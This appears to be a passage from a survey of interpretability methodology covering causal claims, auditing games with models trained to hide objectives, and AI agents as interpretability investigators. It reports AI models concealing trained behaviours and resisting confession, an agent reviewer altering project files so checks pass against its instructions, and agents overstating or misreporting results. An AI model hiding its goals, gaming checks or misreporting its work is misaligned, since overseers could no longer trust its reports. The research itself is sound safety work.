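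Certification protects against sampling error but does not solve non-identifiability. Neither kind of claim shows what the heads do, or that only one set works. In the imaginary model with two parallel circuits, each circuit could receive a valid certificate. Each claim also applies only to the chosen intervention, threshold and distribution of prompts. Because the method can test any candidate that yields successes and failures, it could certify one of Sutter and colleagues' flexible functions on a random network. The certificate would be correct, since the swaps do succeed, but it would not show that the network carries out the algorithm.

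### Stating assumptions and thresholds

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state what connects their measurements to their causal claims, as economists do. Under their proposal, researchers would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they support it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For the Mary and John circuit, the assumptions would include that the 26 heads cover all the relevant routes, that the swaps don't activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

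To show the need for this, Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and such a section would be in the body. One coder also searched the main text of ten papers and found no such section, though six discussed some assumptions informally. The criticism of Wang and colleagues is also too harsh, because they had tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't. An explicit list of assumptions would still have helped readers who remember the 87% figure but not the failed test.

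Another remedy is to set numerical thresholds in advance, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does. Its four thresholds cover how closely an explanation must match a model's outputs, its weights, the effects of changing its components and the effects of removing them. The last two require a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects. But the paper acknowledges that three of the four tests could hardly fail on the model from which it had derived the explanation. Its method of predicting the effects was mathematically almost the same as measuring them. The remaining test, on outputs, missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. When the paper applied the explanation to separately trained models, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, and this failure led to its main finding. Researchers who set a threshold therefore also need to check that a wrong explanation would miss it.

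*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. Mechanistic explanations must also concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, and trace causes step by step. In the paper's terms, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The 87% score for the 26 heads is evidence only of behavioural faithfulness.

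This definition excludes claims that are too vague to test, but it doesn't by itself choose between testable rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found at least two formulas for XOR that matched the intermediate activations under every swap. If a single true explanation exists, researchers would need another kind of evidence to find it.

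### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that having several explanations for the same behaviour doesn't matter, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a system. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use both and don't need to decide between them. Similarly, someone who wants to stop a model from refusing requests needs a direction that works and may not care whether others would work too.

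The comparison with mechanics holds only as long as the rival explanations agree wherever people use them. The two formulations of mechanics are equivalent in every situation they cover, but two circuits that match on sentences about Mary and John may give different results on a sentence with three names, and then it matters which one the model uses. It also matters to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling the name movers looks like a complete solution if one doesn't know about the backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards the pragmatic view, but argues that claims of usefulness need the same controls and estimates of uncertainty as any other claim.

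Strict rules might also discourage work that produces new ideas. If reviewers demanded a list of assumptions for every odd plot, researchers would submit fewer of them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with wild experiments alongside careful theory. Potts, who also signed the reply to Makelov and colleagues, recalls that many researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and is reluctant to steer anyone away from a topic that may turn out to be important. Potts also calls for deeper theoretical work, so the essay is not an argument against rigour.

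The proposals mostly apply at a later stage. Lin and Liu ask for disclosure only from papers that make causal claims. In the audits by He and colleagues, the search for promising heads and the pilot runs used about eight million interventions, and the certificates took another 340,000. The search could choose candidates in any way without invalidating the certificates, because the certificates counted only evidence collected after the search had proposed a candidate.

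## Exploration scored against known answers, and exploration by AI agents

A certificate like those of He and colleagues shows whether one finding holds, but not how often a method of exploration produces true findings. Measuring that requires models with known traits, so researchers train a hidden trait into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know the trait, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, and the exercise an auditing game.

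Anthropic ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to please a reward model, the network that predicts people's ratings in RLHF, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified it by inspecting which SAE features were active, though SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. Four teams are too few to show which technique mattered, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Newer benchmarks therefore use AI agents as investigators, which can start every run without knowing the answer.

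### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, doubting AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the versions on conversations that show the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit its behaviour when asked.

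The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
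| Varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the three most successful conditions, another model wrote many different prompts for the investigator, and no tool read activations. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse.

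An SAE can help an agent find a trait without being essential. In one of the easiest models, the trait is doubt about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. With each of two prompting tools, it found the trait in 15 runs. In another model, which cheats on programming tests, the SAE listed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator than Haiku might narrow it.

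### Traces of narrow training

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a trait by fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples about one subject, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

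δ(j) = average over texts of [ h(tuned, j) − h(original, j) ]

Here h is the residual stream in the middle layer and j is the token's position. They translated δ into words and also added it to the tuned model's activations as it generated text. When they asked a model tuned to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

An agent that saw these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

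Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always favouring baking. As evidence, they replaced the part of the tuned models' activations along δ with the original models' values. The tuned models then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the subject. In one model the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, so there was less to find. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

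Szablewski and colleagues separated how strongly a model shows a trait from how easily tools can read it. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to believe false facts about cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Even so, the results of activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations), steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens varied widely with the training method.

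No training method consistently gave the most readable models. Models were often harder to read when the researchers had worked the trait into the original post-training data, and generally much harder when the models had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A tool's score on planted traits therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted them, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way undesired behaviour arises in practice. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of the main comparison because they gave so little valid signal.

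### Predicting what a different prompt would do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations rather than planting any. They judged each explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers because it treated "max" as the upper limit. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled it.

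Karvonen and colleagues automated such investigations. The model under study answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviour and usually ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling new answers. The researchers used these experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis that Opus had selected for testing.

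For Gemma, this yielded 4,433 claims. The researchers kept those with a concrete cause, balanced the true and false ones, and then removed claims that failed a repeat experiment or involved changing several things at once. This left 1,294 claims.

A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe activations in free text. The table gives the predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

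| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the unfiltered claims. More tool calls didn't help either.

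The tools did change the predictors' answers, in both directions. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named, and it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed where "xqc" came from.

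The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. In the auditing games, by contrast, an investigator can often succeed by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. A cause that is in the prompt doesn't stand out in this way.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to judge such claims about itself, and it came close to Opus 4.8. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, so there is no sign that Qwen used special access to its own workings.

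### Forming a hypothesis and choosing between several

In the experiment, the predictor was given a hypothesis and had to judge whether it was true. People who defend these tools often say the tools are valuable because they suggest hypotheses, which this design doesn't measure. The design also excluded swaps and steering, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to predict.

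Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggesting hypotheses is the hard part. They took four cases in which the inventors of the natural-language autoencoder had used it to explain a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus 4.1 listed this cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Both models succeeded in at least six of ten attempts in every case.

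This is suggestive, but it rests on only four published cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. One case was planning in rhymed poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues had described in March 2025, so the models may have known about it. The test also begins only after somebody has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help people scan many conversations for something odd, as the Jacobian lens did when its word lists suggested that Claude had interpreted false search results as an attack.

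They expect that a frontier model could nearly always reach a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, most guesses are wrong, and identifying the right one is harder than producing it.

### Agents that design their own experiments

AI agents increasingly do both jobs. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studies one attention head or MLP of a circuit at a time. It starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts, writes three to five hypotheses, and chooses experiments to tell them apart, often with new prompts. For example, to find out whether a head in the Mary and John task responds only to giving, it wrote a sentence about talking instead. The agent then revises its hypotheses based on the results. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls to settle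 on an explanation.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with people's published explanations of six circuits. Two of the circuits perform the Mary and John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four handle number comparison, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. The agent's explanations agreed with the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a model that saw one fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

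The comparison was also unreliable. When asked about the Mary and John circuit, Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number, along with their roles, without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task. To see whether Claude was reciting from memory, the researchers replaced part of each experimental result with scrambled data. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, and then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the results, though it may have filled gaps from memory when the results were only partly scrambled.

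The published answers were not always right either. One paper labeled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with this label would have lost marks.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. Each of the 163 components has a known role, and no published analysis reveals these roles. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role, tests that proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test fails. It then assigns each component one of five labels and describes what the whole circuit does.

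| Model behind the agent | Correct label | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Judging by the totals, attention heads appear to have only two of the five labels, and MLPs the other three. If so, giving every component the most common label for its type would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. The descriptions are a better measure. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed later, because their test plans were incomplete, their code broke or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest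 tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a more limited task. For each of 20 concepts, such as the Portuguese language or tax filing, the agent had to find the best matching feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own test sentences and see which features responded. The benchmark scored the chosen feature on how strongly it responded to the concept compared with other features (rank), how well it separated the concept from similar material (selectivity), and how much adding it made Gemma write about the concept (steering). The table compares features chosen by people with those chosen by four agents.

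| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choice | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The people's choice gets 100 for rank by definition, which explains part of the overall gap. The gap in steering is more informative. The agents were far more reliable at finding features that respond to a concept than at finding features that produce it.

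Agents sometimes designed a good test and then misread the result. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that scored 33 on a sentence about a cat, and correctly rejected it after it scored 44 on "Copycat killer". But for Portuguese, it wrote matching sentences in three languages and chose a feature that scored higher on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 picked a feature for clinical symptoms that scored 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called that response negligible in its report.

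### Reports that outrun the code

Errors like these are hard to see in a finished report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the text. They tried it on 30 projects: ten replications of published work by agents, ten open-ended investigations by agents, and ten projects by people.

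One agent repeated the work on the Mary and John circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full set gave a higher correlation, 0.72. In an open-ended project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit did less damage than removing random components.

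The reviewing agent found at least one reproducibility problem in over 90% of the projects, and at least one coherence problem in 80%. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, plus 51 that they had missed. These counts are biased towards finding failures, because a project was counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs. The human reviewers, who had also helped write the paper, rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5. But in early trials the agent sometimes changed a project's files so that the project would pass, which its instructions forbade.

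### Questions without an answer key

Benchmarks require a known answer, which most exploratory research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a tabular model. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

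Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on data they had invented or picked by hand. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One reviewer thought its results came from choices made after seeing the data. The other called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

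Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented data. The agents readily gave up attractive claims in favor of negative results, which is a different fault from the overstatement that Bai and colleagues describe. These findings come from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and had their own answers in mind. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

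### What cheap exploration does to the error rate

Testing a hunch now costs very little. Each investigation for Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation cost about $2 in model use. Their guess that a correct explanation turns up within 10 to 100 attempts gives a rough idea of how many hunches are true. Suppose it is 1 in 50, that a test detects 80% of true hunches, and that 5% of false ones pass by chance. For 1,000 hunches, the expected numbers are:

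| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunches | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Passed one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Passed a second, independent test | 12.8 | 2.45 | 84% |

A researcher who reports everything that passes the first test will be wrong about three times out of four, without having done anything improper. Each test multiplies the odds that a hunch is true by the ratio of the two pass rates:

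odds after = odds before × 0.80 / 0.05 = odds before × 16

The odds that a hunch is true therefore rise from 1:49 to about 1:3 after the first test, and to about 5:1 after the second. But the two tests together discard 7 of the 20 true hunches.

The share of findings that are true doesn't depend on the number of hunches tested. If an agent tests 100,000 hunches, a quarter of its findings will still be true, but it will report 4,900 false ones instead of 49. In practice the share is likely to fall, because people test weaker ideas when testing takes little effort. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

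| Changed assumption | True after one test | True after two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| Only 1 hunch in 500 is true | 3% | 34% |
| Tests detect only 30% of true hunches | 11% | 42% |
| The first test has five independent versions, and passing any one counts | 8% | 59% |
| Half of the false findings share an artefact that also passes the second test | 25% | 33% |

The third row resembles the small tests that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Such tests make a field miss true ideas and make its positive findings less trustworthy. The fourth row is a forking path, because a false hunch has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five versions.

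The last row shows why the second test has to be truly independent of the first. A test that could fail for a different reason, such as an intervention or a comparison with untrained networks, is more useful than repeating the first test with new prompts. It is also practical, because only 65 of the 1,000 hunches get that far.
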